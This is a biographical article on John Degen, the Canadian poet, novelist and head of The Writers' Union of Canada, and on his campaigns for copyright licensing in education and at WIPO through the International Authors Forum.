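# John Degen: Canadian writer, head of The Writers' Union of Canada and copyright advocate

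## Poet, novelist and arts administrator, to 2012

John Degen is a Canadian poet and novelist who has run The Writers' Union of Canada, the national organisation of professionally published writers, since November 2012, first as executive director and now as chief executive officer. He has also chaired the International Authors Forum, a UK-based body of authors' organisations from many countries. According to *John Degen*, his biography on the Canadian bookselling site All Lit Up, he has worked on behalf of other authors for thirty years.

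Outside Canadian publishing, Degen is known mostly for arguing that anyone who copies a writer's work should get permission and pay. He made this case first to commercial websites, then to schools and universities, and lately to developers of artificial intelligence. Before he came to the Union, he had published three books and worked for magazine publishers, freelance writers and a public body that awards grants.

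### Copyright, licences and fair dealing

Copyright is a set of exclusive rights that a writer gets simply by writing something down. The main one, under Canada's Copyright Act, is the sole right to "produce or reproduce the work or any substantial part thereof". Others cover first publication and public performance. Copyright protects the text but not the facts or ideas in it, so anyone may report what an article revealed, but not reprint the article. Someone who buys a book may lend or resell that copy, but gains no right to print more. An employer normally owns the copyright in what its staff write at work. Freelancers own the copyright in their work until they sign it away, so it matters more to them than to salaried reporters.

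A licence is permission to do something the copyright owner could otherwise forbid. The owner keeps the copyright and sets the permitted use, duration and price. A freelancer might license a magazine to print an article once and later sell the same article to a website.

This works well enough for a magazine feature but badly for a teacher who wants thirty photocopies of a four-page story. Finding the author and agreeing on a fee would cost more than the fee itself. Copyright collectives exist to solve that problem. They license works on behalf of the owners, as the law professor Michael Geist writes in *The Upcoming Copyright Clash* (2005). A school board or university pays the collective a flat fee, commonly set per student, and its staff may copy from a very large stock of books and periodicals within set limits. The collective divides the money among publishers and writers based on samples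 of what people copied and records of what each member has published. Each copy earns almost nothing, but the yearly cheque can matter to someone on a writer's income. Access Copyright does this for published works in Canada outside Quebec.

Fair dealing is the main limit on all of this. A contributor to the Canadian magazine Policy Options defines it as a set of exceptions that permit unauthorized use of protected material, under certain conditions and for a number of purposes. The copying must be for a purpose that Parliament has listed, such as research, private study, criticism or news reporting, and it must also be fair, which depends on factors such as how much the user took and whether the copying harms the market for the work. Parliament added education to the list only in 2012. Copying that passes both tests requires no licence and no fee. Each time fair dealing widens, a collective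 can charge for less copying, and most of Degen's disputes over copyright in education are about how much less.

### Plays, poems and a novel about the Stanley Cup

Degen, born in Toronto in 1965, holds a master's degree in English literature from the University of Toronto. He began by writing plays as well as poetry. An author entry archived by Library and Archives Canada (2006) lists two plays produced in Toronto, *Broken Line Highway* and *Then and Now*. *Broken Line Highway* won a Victoria University playwriting competition in 1990, and Degen won the Okanagan Award for Short Fiction in 1993. From 1994 to 1999 he published and edited *Ink*, a national literary quarterly he had founded. Before he represented freelance writers, he also freelanced himself, writing arts journalism for *The Globe and Mail*, *NOW* and several smaller papers.

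Pedlar Press published Degen's first poetry collection, *Animal Life in Bucharest*, in the spring of 2000. The 64-page book has black-and-white photographs and grew out of a journey through Eastern Europe in 1994. Most of the poems are short-lined sketches of a walk through the Romanian capital, and dogs appear throughout. In "Reluctance", strays watch from the hulk of an abandoned aircraft as a plane comes in to land. The poet Ken Babstock (2013) chose that poem for a column on how poems work, *Ken Babstock on John Degen*. Jacqueline Turner (2000), reviewing *Animal Life in Bucharest* for the book-trade magazine *Quill & Quire*, liked the way Degen turned the animals' gaze on the visitor, because it let him avoid the travel writer's usual stance. She thought that this did not always work and that he sometimes remained plainly an outsider looking in. In her view, the writing "really starts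 to move" in the prose poems.

The same press published the 88-page *Killing Things* in April 2002. The settings now include London, New York, Washington and, often, Toronto, and fish replace dogs as the recurring image. In her review, Jana Prikryl (2002) found a wider range of subjects and styles than in the first book, and poems that ramble before they become rewarding. She complained that references to the Annex, a Toronto neighbourhood near the university, were so frequent that some poems seemed to her written for its residents.

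The novel, *The Uninvited Guest*, reached a larger public. Nightwood Editions published it in the spring of 2006, and the distributor Harbour Publishing's page for the book gives the date as 25 May. The novel follows the Stanley Cup, the trophy of North American professional hockey. Stan Cooper, a timekeeper at the rink in Toronto, botches the clock during the 1951 play-offs because he has just seen his wife with his friend in the expensive seats. That summer the Cup disappears for two months. Stan finds it and becomes its keeper, travelling with it wherever the winning players take it. Tony Chiello, a former defenceman, inherits the job and escorts the Cup to Romania for the wedding of the first Romanian-born player to win it. There he hears many stories about life under the dictatorship and learns that people play backgammon very fast.

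Degen resisted the label "hockey novel". He told the short-story writer Michael Bryson in *TDR Interview* in October 2006 that he considered it a book about tyranny, specifically "the tyranny of desire". He meant that people shape their lives around one thing they badly want, which is the Cup for one character and a handful of oranges for another.

Reviewers mostly enjoyed *The Uninvited Guest* (2006). Steven Galloway in *The Globe and Mail* called it "a very fine book", and Nancy Wigston in *Books in Canada* praised the storytelling and the depth of even the minor characters. Quill and Quire's review admired the prose line by line but found two or three novels' worth of material crammed into one, with the first half nearly irrelevant by the end. Ron Nurwisah, in the magazine *Broken Pencil*, also thought it was finely written but had too much story. That two reviewers found the same fault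 is fairly good evidence that it is real. The novel was still shortlisted for the Amazon.ca/Books in Canada First Novel Award, which Degen's biographies date to 2006 and the distributor's page to both 2006 and 2007. One of the jurors, Sean Virgo, compared him to Milan Kundera without the arrogance. Degen's next novel, *Seldom Seen Road*, came much later.

### Three jobs in the arts

None of this paid a living wage, and Degen has had a day job for most of his career. The first of three jobs that led him to the Union was communications manager of Magazines Canada, listed in the trade blog Canadian Magazines' *John Degen leaving Ontario Arts Council to become E.D. of The Writers* (2012). Magazines Canada (2015) describes itself as the national trade association for Canadian-owned magazines. It lobbies governments, serves advertisers, helps its members sell copies and trains people in the business,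 so Degen was working for the companies that buy freelance writing.

By October 2006 Degen was executive director of the Professional Writers Association of Canada (PWAC), which freelancers had founded in 1976 as the Periodical Writers Association and renamed in 2005. Around the time of the name change, its president, Gordon Graham, wrote in *PWAC* that it had more than 560 members in 22 chapters; the trade magazine Masthead reported 600 members by January 2008. The association lobbied governments, took part in Access Copyright, ran a yearly conference and gave freelancers a place to compare notes on clients and contracts. Degen managed the association and spoke for it publicly, but as its administrator he could not be a member. He spent much of his time on publishing contracts and on complaints from writers who had found their articles on somebody else's website. PWAC had just surveyed writers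 across the country, and Degen told Bryson that average incomes had fallen over the previous ten years, though he called himself an optimist.

In October 2008 the Ontario Arts Council, the provincial government's arts funding agency, named Degen its literature officer to replace Lorraine Filyer, who was retiring. A literature officer runs grant programmes. When the post changed hands again, the council's *Derek Mascarenhas steps in as interim literature officer* (2023) listed English-language grants to writers for new work, to literary organisations and to publishers.

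At the Ontario Arts Council, Degen administered a $4 million budget for Ontario's writers, publishers and literary presenters, according to his biography at a Toronto university, the Centre for Free Expression's *John Degen*. Reports of his appointment in 2008 mention about $450,000 a year, which was for magazines only. Canadian Magazines' *Lorraine Filyer to retire as literature officer of Ontario Arts Council* (2008) explains that under Filyer, a jury awarded that money each year to more than 30 literary and cultural titles, or about $15,000 each. If the two figures are from roughly the same years, magazines received about a ninth of the budget.

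The same biography says that he extended the office's grants further into northern and Indigenous communities. In December 2009 he circulated a notice of a separate competition for writers in Ontario's north, with a deadline of 25 January 2010 and cheques to follow before the end of March (Degen, 2009). Outside work, he hosted a literary podcast, *The Book Room*.

### "Copyright = oxygen"

Degen became known in the copyright debate while he was at PWAC. The federal government was preparing to rewrite a copyright statute that mostly predated the internet, and in November 2007 he set out his case on his blog. Russell McOrmond, a software consultant who was both a friend and a regular opponent, often compared copyright to water, saying that we die of thirst with too little and drown with too much. Degen (2007) replied in *copyright = oxygen* that a working writer either has copyright or does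 not.

Degen's argument started from complaints he had received that commercial sites were copying whole articles without permission or payment. When writers objected, the copiers had stock replies. One was that the article was already free on the internet, to which Degen replied that it was free to read, not to reuse. Another was that the information was in the public interest. He replied that nobody was locking up information, only asking for respect for a text. The reply that worried him most was that the copying was for educational purposes and the writer had received full credit. He thought such claims would follow if Parliament wrote an exception for education into the law, which he called "a disastrous loophole in the making". He argued that teachers and students could get what they needed cheaply through licensing, and the writer would still be paid.

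Degen did not object to free copies in themselves. When the novelist Sheila Heti was offering the full text of one of her books online, he held her up as a model because she owned the copyright and had made the choice herself.

In the comments under the post, McOrmond identified a real weakness in Degen's argument. The copying Degen described was already illegal, so tougher law would not stop it. McOrmond argued that writers lacked enforcement and a statute simple enough for ordinary people to follow. He also thought that creators would sometimes earn more from a weaker right. Under a statutory licence, anyone may use a work without asking if they pay, and he expected this to bring in more money than lawsuits for some kinds of online sharing. Degen answered that by "strong" copyright he meant unweakened, not necessarily increased. This partly meets the objection, because a new exception could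 legalise copying that the existing law forbade, even if Degen's examples came from people who were breaking that law. On the statutory licence, the two wanted different things, since Degen cared about being asked as well as being paid. He wrote that his starting point was "not money; it's respect".

Six months later Degen, then head of PWAC, surprised both camps by giving away his novel *The Uninvited Guest* as a PDF. *Degen Offers Free Download of Novel* (Geist, 2008) reported the offer on 13 May 2008, and Degen explained it on 17 May in a *Globe and Mail* essay titled "Who needs copyright, anyway?" In the passage reproduced in the Public Broadcasting blog post *A Cease Fire in Copyfight?* (2008), he wrote that "the war, if there ever was one, is over," but denied having surrendered and still insisted on a workable economic model for writers, publishers and booksellers. He reasoned that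 readers who liked the file could advertise the book by passing it on, that some would buy a copy, and that he kept the copyright, including the film rights.

Geist (2008), by then the best-known academic critic of the copyright lobby, wrote only two sentences about Degen's essay in *Who Needs Copyright, Anyway?*, though he could easily have gloated. He reported that the essay "declares that there is no copyright crisis" and said who Degen was. Readers were sharper in the comments below. One called the essay a "flawed diatribe" and said its author had ended up changing his business model, as the critics had urged for years. On a Stanford law school site, Zohar Efroni (2008), in *Who needs copyright, anyway?*, praised the essay's frankness but doubted that the copyright war was over.

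Degen had said of Heti that the owner decides, and the free novel fits that view because its owner chose to give it away. The talk of peace is harder to reconcile with the rest of his work. At IT World Canada, McOrmond compared the essay with the platform of the Creators' Copyright Coalition, an alliance that included PWAC and whose programme Degen had defended. The coalition wanted internet providers to share liability if they failed to remove infringing material after a complaint. It also wanted the existing scheme of payments for private copying to cover every kind of work, and fair dealing for research or private study to exclude commercial purposes. McOrmond politely asked whether Degen really believed the essay or the platform. Probably the fairest reading is that he thought panic was silly but still wanted better law, though the coalition was asking for much more than the "unweakened"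 copyright he wrote about on his blog.

When the arts council job became public in October 2008, Degen wrote on his website that he was "tired of the struggle over copyright in this country" and needed "to officially pull back from the debate" (quoted in Canadian Magazines, *PWAC executive director Degen named literature officer of the Ontario Arts Council*, 2008). He added that his opinions had not changed and that he hoped to work for creators more effectively. He did not explain why he needed to withdraw, but an official who gives public money to both writers and publishers has an obvious reason to stay out of a lobbying fight. In November 2010, still at the arts council and with a new copyright bill before Parliament, Degen (2010) returned to the debate on his blog, accusing Geist of misrepresenting writers' groups and doubting the good faith of his call for compromise.

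## The Writers' Union and the dispute over copying in education, from 2012

Degen started at the Union on 26 November 2012, succeeding Kelly Duffin. In a press release quoted in *John Degen leaving Ontario Arts Council*, he said he would happily have stayed at the arts council until retirement. He also complained of "far too many gloomy predictions" about writing as a profession and thought there had never been a better time to be writing in Canada. Less than six years later, he told members of Parliament that many Canadian authors had "simply called it a day".

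The dispute that changed his tone began before he started the job. On 12 November, the national association of community colleges held the first of a series of seminars on its new fair dealing policy at a Toronto airport hotel. Degen attended with a couple of Union members who, in his words, "attempted to air their views". On 7 December, The Writers' Union of Canada announced that Canadian writers had been removed from an education-sector seminar, and asked teachers, professors and students for a frank conversation.

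Degen runs a small office and speaks for the members of The Writers' Union of Canada, who numbered 2,100 in 2018. Copyright takes up much of his job, but not all of it. In June 2013, the union questioned a plan to digitise the national archives' holdings and publicly expressed concern about authors whose publisher, McArthur & Company, had closed. It also awards a $10,000 prize for a first book of short stories and runs workshops on self-publishing. By November 2025, its staff page listed Degen as chief executive officer.

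### How schools and universities stopped paying

York University in Toronto held a licence from Access Copyright from 1994 to 2010. By the end, it paid $3.38 a year for each full-time student, plus ten cents for every page copied into a course pack (a bundle of readings that students buy for a class). These prices come from a plain-language summary of the later Supreme Court of Canada case, *York University v. Canadian Copyright Licensing Agency (Access Copyright)* (2021).

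In March 2010 Access Copyright asked the Copyright Board, the federal tribunal that sets collectives' prices, to approve a tariff of $45 per student, a standard price for every university. The Board imposed an interim tariff that roughly matched the old licence while it considered the request. York University paid until July 2011 and then stopped, relying on other licences, subscriptions and open-access material, according to University Affairs' *Supreme Court sides with York University in copyright tariff dispute*.

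Parliament had not yet changed fair dealing. Meera Nair, copyright officer at a technical institute in Alberta, emphasized this in a reply to Degen in Policy Options (2017). She argued that the collective itself had started driving universities away by demanding higher fees and intrusive monitoring, which made them question the licence's value. Degen usually begins his account in 2012. York's departure is good evidence for Nair's explanation of why institutions began leaving, though the law may still explain why so few came back.

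In 2012, Parliament added education to the purposes allowed under fair dealing. In July of that year, the Supreme Court ruled on a case that the education ministers had brought over the price of copying in schools. That price had risen from about $2.50 to $4.81 per student, according to testimony on openparliament.ca, or some $19 million a year for four million students. The Court held that a teacher who hands out a short excerpt shares the student's purpose of research or private study, which fair dealing already covered. The ministers stopped paying in 2013.

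The ministers' council and the associations of colleges and universities then wrote guidelines for staff. These allowed a teacher to copy up to a tenth of a book, or a whole chapter, article or poem, without permission or payment. Glenn Rollans, president of the Association of Canadian Publishers, said in the House of Commons Standing Committee on Industry, Science and Technology's *Evidence* (2018) that the limits and some of the wording came from the old licences. Teachers carried on as before, he said, and "the only thing that happened was that compensation dropped out". Access Copyright's income from schools, colleges and universities fell by 89.1% between 2012 and its 2017 accounts, according to a witness quoted on openparliament.ca.

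The Copyright Board came closest to a neutral verdict on the schools. Access Copyright's *Copying in Schools* reports that the Board found little evidence that schools followed the guidelines and declined to endorse them. The Board concluded that public schools copied more than 150 million pages a year beyond what fair dealing allowed. It agreed with Degen that schools owed writers money, but set the fee at $2.41 per student, about half the earlier price. An appeal court later told the Board to reconsider the rate.

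### What one university's licence is worth to a writer

The Copyright Board of Canada did not set final prices for universities until December 2019, and it backdated them. *Access Copyright Tariffs* (2019) gives $24.80 per student for 2011 to 2014 and $14.31 for 2015 to 2017. The Board derived both prices from model licences that the universities' own association had negotiated and that already included a discount for fair dealing.

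York had the equivalent of 45,000 full-time students. At $24.80 each, it would have owed $1,116,000 a year, or about $644,000 at the later rate. David Swail of the Canadian Publishers' Council estimated, in testimony published on openparliament.ca, that about half of all licence money went to writers and other contributors and the rest to publishers. Half of York's larger bill, $558,000, split equally among the 12,800 creators Access Copyright (2019) said it represented, would give each about $44 before the collective's running costs.

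Access Copyright does not split the money equally, and it wanted institutions to report their copying so that it could pay the right people. But if it did split the money equally, the average member would receive about the price of a restaurant meal from one large university. Swail estimated that the whole system was worth about $30 million a year, which on the same assumptions comes to nearly $1,200 per creator.

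### "5 Seriously Dumb Myths About Copyright"

For World Book and Copyright Day in 2015, Degen wrote a countdown of five "myths" about copyright that he wanted journalists to stop repeating. It appeared on the blogging site Medium, and the International Publishers Association (2015) also carried it. Brandon Butler, who worked at a clinic that advises artists and authors on copyright, responded to all five. He thought two of the myths were proven facts and only one was plainly false.

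Degen first disputed the claim that artists feel restricted by copyright. He said that cyclists do not feel restricted by bike paths, that working artists know the difference between remixing and copying, and that anyone who doubts it should ask one. Butler pointed out that researchers had asked artists. Patricia Aufderheide and Peter Jaszi found in 2004 that fear of liability and the cost of clearing rights constrained documentary film-makers, and they later found that visual artists censored themselves. This research contradicts Degen, but some of the fear came from confusion about the law, so it supports clearer rules as well as looser ones.

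The next myth was that copyright harms the public domain, the stock of works that anyone may use freely. Degen answered that protected books are easy to find, and gave *The Little Prince* as an example. Butler cited the legal scholar Paul Heald, who took a random sample of more than 2,000 new books on sale at Amazon and found more titles from the 1880s than from the 1980s. Butler's argument is much stronger, because *The Little Prince* is one of the most popular books in the world and its availability is weak evidence that an ordinary novel from 1985 is easy to find.

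Degen and Butler disagreed about whether copyright attacks artistic freedom. Degen wrote that owning his expression is a human right, recognised in the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. Butler agreed that copyright leaves its owner free, but said that it can stop another artist from using the work. He added that Degen had ignored the first half of the relevant article, which covers everyone's right to take part in cultural life. Two years later, in Policy Options (2017), Degen denied that this half entitled people to culture free of charge. His reply addressed people who want free books, but not Butler's objection about artists who want to build on someone else's work.

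Degen more or less conceded that copyright costs consumers money: "We call that 'the economy'." Butler replied that the real question was whether it burdens them too much, including by making some books no longer available.

The last claim Degen disputed was that copyright only helps corporations. He said that a corporation at least offers him a contract, which pirates never do. Butler agreed that the claim was false but thought Degen had chosen one that was easy to refute. He argued that the last twenty years of a very long copyright term mostly benefit corporate owners. Much of Degen's essay could be right without answering Butler's complaint, because Degen was defending the existence of copyright and Butler mainly objected to its length and reach.

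### Degen's case to Parliament

Parliament considered the reach of copyright when it reviewed the Copyright Act in 2018 and 2019, hearing 263 witnesses. Degen had already been making his case in the press. Degen (2016) compared writers to anyone else who provides a professional service and expects a fee, in *Copyright disagreement between educational sector and writers ongoing*, published in *The Hill Times*. In *Policy Options*, he rejected the idea that copyright should balance creators against users, because creators are a small group and users include everybody, even creators. He proposed a moratorium on new exceptions.

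On 26 April 2018, Degen told the industry committee that the law should take education out of fair dealing and require collective licensing for educational copying. He said that writers had lost 80% of their licensing income while schools and universities copied 600 million pages a year. A licence at $26 per student would cost many universities a fraction of 1% of their budgets. When asked about the source of the 600 million figure, he said that over half came from evidence in the York case and the rest from past licensing data. The figure therefore includes some copying from before the shift to digital reading.

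Degen's most useful contribution was to distinguish between individuals and institutions. He told the committee that a student who photocopies an article in a library should have broad rights, but that an institution's rights should be "as narrow as possible" so that it does not destroy an existing market. He pointed to Britain, where the education exception does not apply if a licence is available.

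Universities replied that they were still paying, but for different things. Allan Bell, a librarian at the University of British Columbia, gave the most detailed account in the House of Commons Standing Committee on Canadian Heritage's *Evidence* (2018). He said digital resources had grown from 21% of the library's resources in 2002 to 82% in 2017, and the licences generally allowed the university to share the material with students. The library had already licensed 54% of the readings in its online course system, 10% were open access and 19% relied on fair dealing. The university bought one-off permissions for the rest. The University of Toronto's libraries spent $27.7 million on acquisitions in 2017–18, three quarters of it on electronic resources.

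Degen dismissed online readings as "course packs in digital clothing". Bell's breakdown is a strong answer to that for at least one university, where fair dealing covered less than a fifth of the material. Degen had a stronger argument when he said that the money went mostly to expensive foreign journals. A subscription to a chemistry database does not help a Canadian poet whose work is used in a first-year class. When a member of Parliament asked Mark Hanna of Humber College whether the databases the college licensed paid their authors, he said he had no insight into that. Nair warned that tougher law would send more money abroad, because foreign firms dominate educational publishing. If she is right, much of the existing spending must go abroad too.

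Bell also exposed a difficulty with Degen's remedy when he said that his university relied on the Supreme Court's 2012 decision about research and private study, not on Parliament's amendment. Deleting the word "education" would leave that decision standing, so the remedy would depend mostly on compulsory licensing, the more drastic of Degen's two requests.

### Why writers earn less

The Union's best-known evidence is its 2018 income survey, which almost 1,500 Canadian authors answered. Their average net income from writing was $9,380 and the median was under $4,000, so a few high earners pull the average up. The Tyee (2021) compared the average with a salary of $65,503 across the information and cultural industries. Eric Enno Tamm, then the Union's chair, told the heritage committee that incomes had fallen 27% in three years and 78% in real terms over twenty years. Royalties from educational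 copying were down 42% in five years. Authors chose whether to reply and reported their own earnings, and those who had lost money perhaps had more reason to answer.

Degen told the same committee that many factors had lowered incomes and that digital disruption was "a large part of that". But he saw "a direct link" between the 27% fall and the missing education royalties.

The link appears limited, judging by the survey's numbers. If the two percentages are comparable, the average writer earned about $42,600 twenty years earlier, in 2017 dollars, and about $12,800 in 2014. On those figures, roughly nine tenths of the long decline had happened by 2014, soon after the schools stopped paying. In 2006, Degen was already reporting a ten-year fall in freelancers' incomes. The average writer's income fell by about $3,500 in the three years after 2014, and the old licences had been worth perhaps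 $1,200 to an average member of Access Copyright. The licences would therefore account for about a third of that fall, though this is a rough estimate because the two groups are not the same people.

The Quebec Writers' Federation cites a 2017 study, prepared for the Union and its Quebec counterpart, that found similar declines in Britain, France, the United States and Australia, none of which had Canada's 2012 amendment. Victoria Owen, chief librarian at the University of Toronto Scarborough, suggested looking at how publishers divide the money, since their profit margins rose from 9.4% to 10.2% between 2012 and 2016.

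Degen's side also used a 2015 PricewaterhouseCoopers study of the economic damage from the guidelines, which he helped present at a United Nations agency in Geneva that December. Intellectual Property Watch (2015) noted that Access Copyright had commissioned the study, and Nair called its findings selective. Writers did lose most of a modest payment for work that schools and universities still used, and that complaint is sound even though the lost licence income cannot explain most of a 78% fall.

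### York University at the Supreme Court

Access Copyright sued York in 2013 to collect the interim tariff, and York asked the court to declare its guidelines fair. The Federal Court sided with Access Copyright on both points in 2017. Degen wrote that summer that the judgment had "completely discredited" the education sector's view of fair dealing. In 2020 the Federal Court of Appeal agreed that the guidelines were unfair but held that York did not have to pay the tariff.

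In *York University v. Access Copyright* (2021), the Supreme Court of Canada unanimously dismissed both sides' appeals on 30 July 2021. The Union was one of many interveners. Justice Abella wrote that a tariff limits what a collective may charge people who want its licence, but cannot force the licence on anyone else. If it could, a single unfair copy would become a "tripwire" and leave York owing more than a million dollars a year. A university that copies unfairly without a licence is liable for infringement. The authors and publishers could sue for that, but Access Copyright could not, because its members had given it only a non-exclusive licence.

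The Court declined to decide whether York's guidelines were fair because no copyright owners were parties to the case. But it criticised the lower courts for judging fairness "exclusively from the institutional perspective" and overlooking the rights of students. This was awkward for Degen, whose argument to Parliament began from the institution. The scale of copying can still count against a university, but under this ruling a court cannot decide the matter simply by reading fair dealing as narrowly as possible for institutions.

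Michael Geist, Degen's old opponent, welcomed the decision, in which the Court quoted his view that fair dealing means fairness to owners and users alike. The Internet Archive's *Supreme Court of Canada Reaffirms Public Access* (2021) quotes him as writing that the decision "removes any doubt" about the Court's support for users' rights.

Parliament could still give Degen what he wants. After two Commons committees reported on the Copyright Act in 2019, The Writers' Union of Canada welcomed a recommendation that the government promote a return to collective licensing. The April 2022 federal budget promised relief to unpaid copyright holders, but about a year later the Quebec Writers' Federation complained that little had changed. It repeated Access Copyright's figure of more than $200 million in unpaid royalties. Since the 2021 ruling, that amount has been hard to call a debt, because institutions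 that refuse the licence do not owe the tariff.

As of 2026, the situation appears unchanged since the Court's ruling. Universities don't have to buy a licence from Access Copyright, and whether their copying guidelines are fair remains unsettled. A writer who objects must sue over particular copies, which few would find worthwhile for one photocopied chapter. Degen had objected to leaving the matter to judges even before the ruling: "We can't afford to endlessly defend our rights in costly litigation".

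## The International Authors Forum, from 2013

Degen has also taken the Canadian dispute abroad, as chair of the International Authors Forum (IAF). Each country writes its own copyright law, but most have signed treaties that set minimum protections and limit the exceptions a country may allow. Governments discuss new international rules at the World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO), a United Nations agency in Geneva. Publishers and libraries already had worldwide bodies to speak for them there. Jewell (2014) explains that people in those discussions had acknowledged for some years that authors were missing.

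### Who belongs to the IAF, and who runs it

The British novelist Maureen Duffy did much to get the IAF started. It became a company in the United Kingdom on 19 April 2013 and launched at WIPO's headquarters on 16 December. Duffy said that in far too many countries local authors had no organisation behind them and "tend to get ripped off". Joanne Harris, who wrote the novel *Chocolat*, said that authors sometimes give work away but want to choose where and when. "It's all a matter of respect," she said in a press release from the International Authors Forum (2013). Degen had said much the same on his blog six years earlier, and had then given away a novel.

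Only organisations can join the IAF, which had 28 members in March 2014 and later grew to more than 80. The International Authors Forum's *OUR MEMBERS* lists writers' unions and groups of translators, illustrators and photographers from Malawi to Iceland. Degen's Union is on the list, as are the Canadian Authors Association, the Writers Federation of New Brunswick and the Union's Quebec counterpart. The list also includes many copyright collectives, often called collecting societies outside Canada.

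Degen's biography at the Centre for Free Expression describes the Union and the IAF as together "serving and representing over 650,000 authors worldwide". Nearly all of them belong to other organisations that are members of the IAF. The IAF has since raised its figure to 700,000 and then, in a statement published by WIPO, to well over 750,000. The Union's 2,100 members in 2018 were about 0.3% of the total claimed that year. The Authors' Licensing and Collecting Society (ALCS), a British member of the IAF, had 114,000 writers in 2022, about 15% of the latest figure. A British novelist can easily belong to both ALCS and the Society of Authors, which is also an IAF member, so adding up the organisations' memberships would count some people twice. The total is a fair measure of the reach of the IAF's network, but not of how many writers have endorsed Degen or his views.

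A steering committee oversees the work and meets mostly by teleconference. Members elect it every two years, according to the International Authors Forum's *governance* page. ALCS has supplied secretarial and back-office support, and its chief executive, Owen Atkinson, was a director of the IAF company from its first day until October 2022. His successor at ALCS, Barbara Hayes, is now the IAF's treasurer. Collecting societies earn their income from licences, so they gain directly when governments choose licensing over free copying. Writers gain too, but the societies' role in running the IAF is relevant when weighing its case for licensing.

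### Degen's terms as chair

Degen became chair in 2014, according to the IAF's *Election of Officers and Steering Committee* (2022). Access Copyright called him chair that July in *Canadian educational fair dealing policies raised at authors’ meeting in Geneva* (2014). The members re-elected him unopposed on 22 March 2022.

The evidence that he remained chair after that is less direct. Two more elections were due, in 2024 and 2026. *Company Overview for INTERNATIONAL AUTHORS FORUM (08496616)*, from the British company register, Companies House, lists Degen as a director since August 2021 with no resignation, and the IAF's website still listed him as chair in June 2026. He has very probably served without a break for twelve years, though neither source is a record of the elections. He became a director seven years after becoming chair because the company had only two directors until 2021,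 Atkinson and a Swedish executive, Mats Lindberg.

The 2026 annual meeting, in Mexico City, was the IAF's first in Latin America. *IAF in Mexico City* (Barone, 2026) describes a new project to support authors in Africa, developed with the African Regional Intellectual Property Organisation, but mentions no election or change of chair. Around the time of the meeting, the IAF also admitted ten organisations, including a poets' circle from Trinidad and Tobago, a writers' foundation from South Africa and a Colombian body that sells copying licences (Barone, 2026, *IAF welcomes ten new members from across the globe at the AGM*).

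As chair, Degen mostly speaks in public for authors, often alongside publishers. He joined Bodour Al Qasimi, then president of the International Publishers Association, on a panel at the Frankfurt Book Fair (International Authors Forum, 2021). In August 2022 he spoke for the forum after a man attacked the novelist Salman Rushdie in New York State. A secretariat handles the daily work, and by 2026 it had six people, including the secretary general, Kevin Fitzgerald.

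### How an observer works on governments

Governments make up WIPO's Standing Committee on Copyright and Related Rights. The IAF attends as a permanent observer, so it can speak but not vote, and it needs a government to take up anything it wants.

The International Authors Forum is most visible when it reads statements to the whole committee. At the 48th session, in 2026, it made statements on copyright exceptions, the digital environment, payments to visual artists and a proposed study of film and television authors' rights, according to Barone's *IAF at the 48th Session of the SCCR*. Side events give it more time with delegates than a short speech does. It also meets officials outside Geneva. In 2026 it joined a delegation that met the head of Mexico's copyright institute.

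Degen seems to have played a small part in the committee's sessions. The International Authors Forum's *News* (2017) records that Hayes spoke for the IAF on artists' payments at the 34th session. Duffy did so the following year, and Luke Alcott, a staff member, spoke on library loans in 2019.

Robert Levine, an American journalist, welcomed the International Authors Forum (IAF) at its launch because so many groups at WIPO already represented publishers. However, it often lobbies alongside publishers' groups. Before the committee's session in April 2024, it signed a joint statement with seven other bodies, including the International Publishers Association. Authors and publishers have the same interest when a school stops paying, but their interests differ when they negotiate contracts with each other, and the IAF also campaigns for fairer publishing contracts.

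### Copyright exceptions, and what libraries want

Countries that have signed the main copyright treaties may create only exceptions that pass a "three-step test". An exception must cover a special case, not conflict with the normal ways of selling the work, and not unreasonably harm the owner's legitimate interests. The test is open to wide interpretation. African governments, as a group, want an international legal instrument on exceptions for libraries, archives, museums, schools and research, according to Mondaq's *Namibia now leads African Group in negotiations*. A binding instrument could require countries to allow certain copying without permission, where today they mostly decide for themselves.

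The IAF prefers licensing and cites Canada as a warning. In July 2014, Degen spoke at an IAF event in WIPO's building about the addition of education to fair dealing and the harm he saw it doing to Canadian writers and publishers. Publishers reissued his essay on copyright "myths" before a WIPO meeting the next year. The International Authors Forum (2019) told the committee that Canada's change had caused "significant losses of income", which it called likely unintended but unjust.

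In IFLA's *Statement Of Principles On Copyright Exceptions And Limitations For Libraries And Archive*, by contrast, the international library federation and its partner EIFL describe libraries as guardians of cultural heritage and collective memory, and argue that many countries' copyright exceptions, especially those for preservation, have not kept up with digital content. Unlike a printed book, which can sit on a shelf for a century, a digital file may need repeated copying to stay readable. American library groups also back the African proposal. The Association of Research Libraries' *Text-Based Work on Limitations and Exceptions in SCCR/48* (2026) reports that the Library Copyright Alliance joined a letter to delegates supporting it.

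The librarians seem clearly right about preservation. A library that copies a decaying book nobody sells takes no income from the author, and an exception for such copying would probably pass the three-step test. Education is a harder case, because schools and universities are the main customers for some books and a broad exception could replace sales and licences. The IAF accepts narrow exceptions. It has called access for blind readers a commendable goal and approvingly cited the Marrakesh Treaty, under which countries allow accessible copies.

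Governments have not even decided what form an agreement should take. According to WIPO, its legal counsel explained the available kinds of instrument at the 48th session. For the next session, the committee's chair is to prepare an informal paper on preservation, education and people with disabilities that the Marrakesh Treaty does not cover.

### Payment for library loans

A public lending right pays authors when public libraries lend their books. The money normally comes from the government, and readers still borrow for free. Some countries pay by the number of loans and others by the number of copies libraries hold.

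Sierra Leone raised public lending right at WIPO in October 2019. Alcott thanked its delegates and supported their call for a study, as the International Authors Forum's *IAF statement on Public Lending Right at SCCR 39* shows. The committee discussed the subject from November 2020 and received a study by the researcher Sabine Richly. In April 2025 it welcomed the revised version as a useful reference and, WIPO reports, closed the topic. Governments that want such a scheme can consult the study, but the discussions did not oblige them to create one.

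WIPO's account mentions no opponents. The most likely difficulty is money, particularly in poorer countries, where a government with a fixed sum for libraries might buy fewer books in order to pay authors. The IAF's case is much stronger if the payments come from new funds.

### A share of the resale price

Visual artists have a different complaint. A painter may sell a canvas for $1,000, and a collector may later resell it for $100,000. Under an artist's resale right, the painter or the painter's heirs would receive a small percentage of the later price, so a 4% royalty would bring $4,000. The Berne Convention lets a country that has this right withhold it from artists whose own country does not, so when a government adopts the right, its artists also gain abroad.

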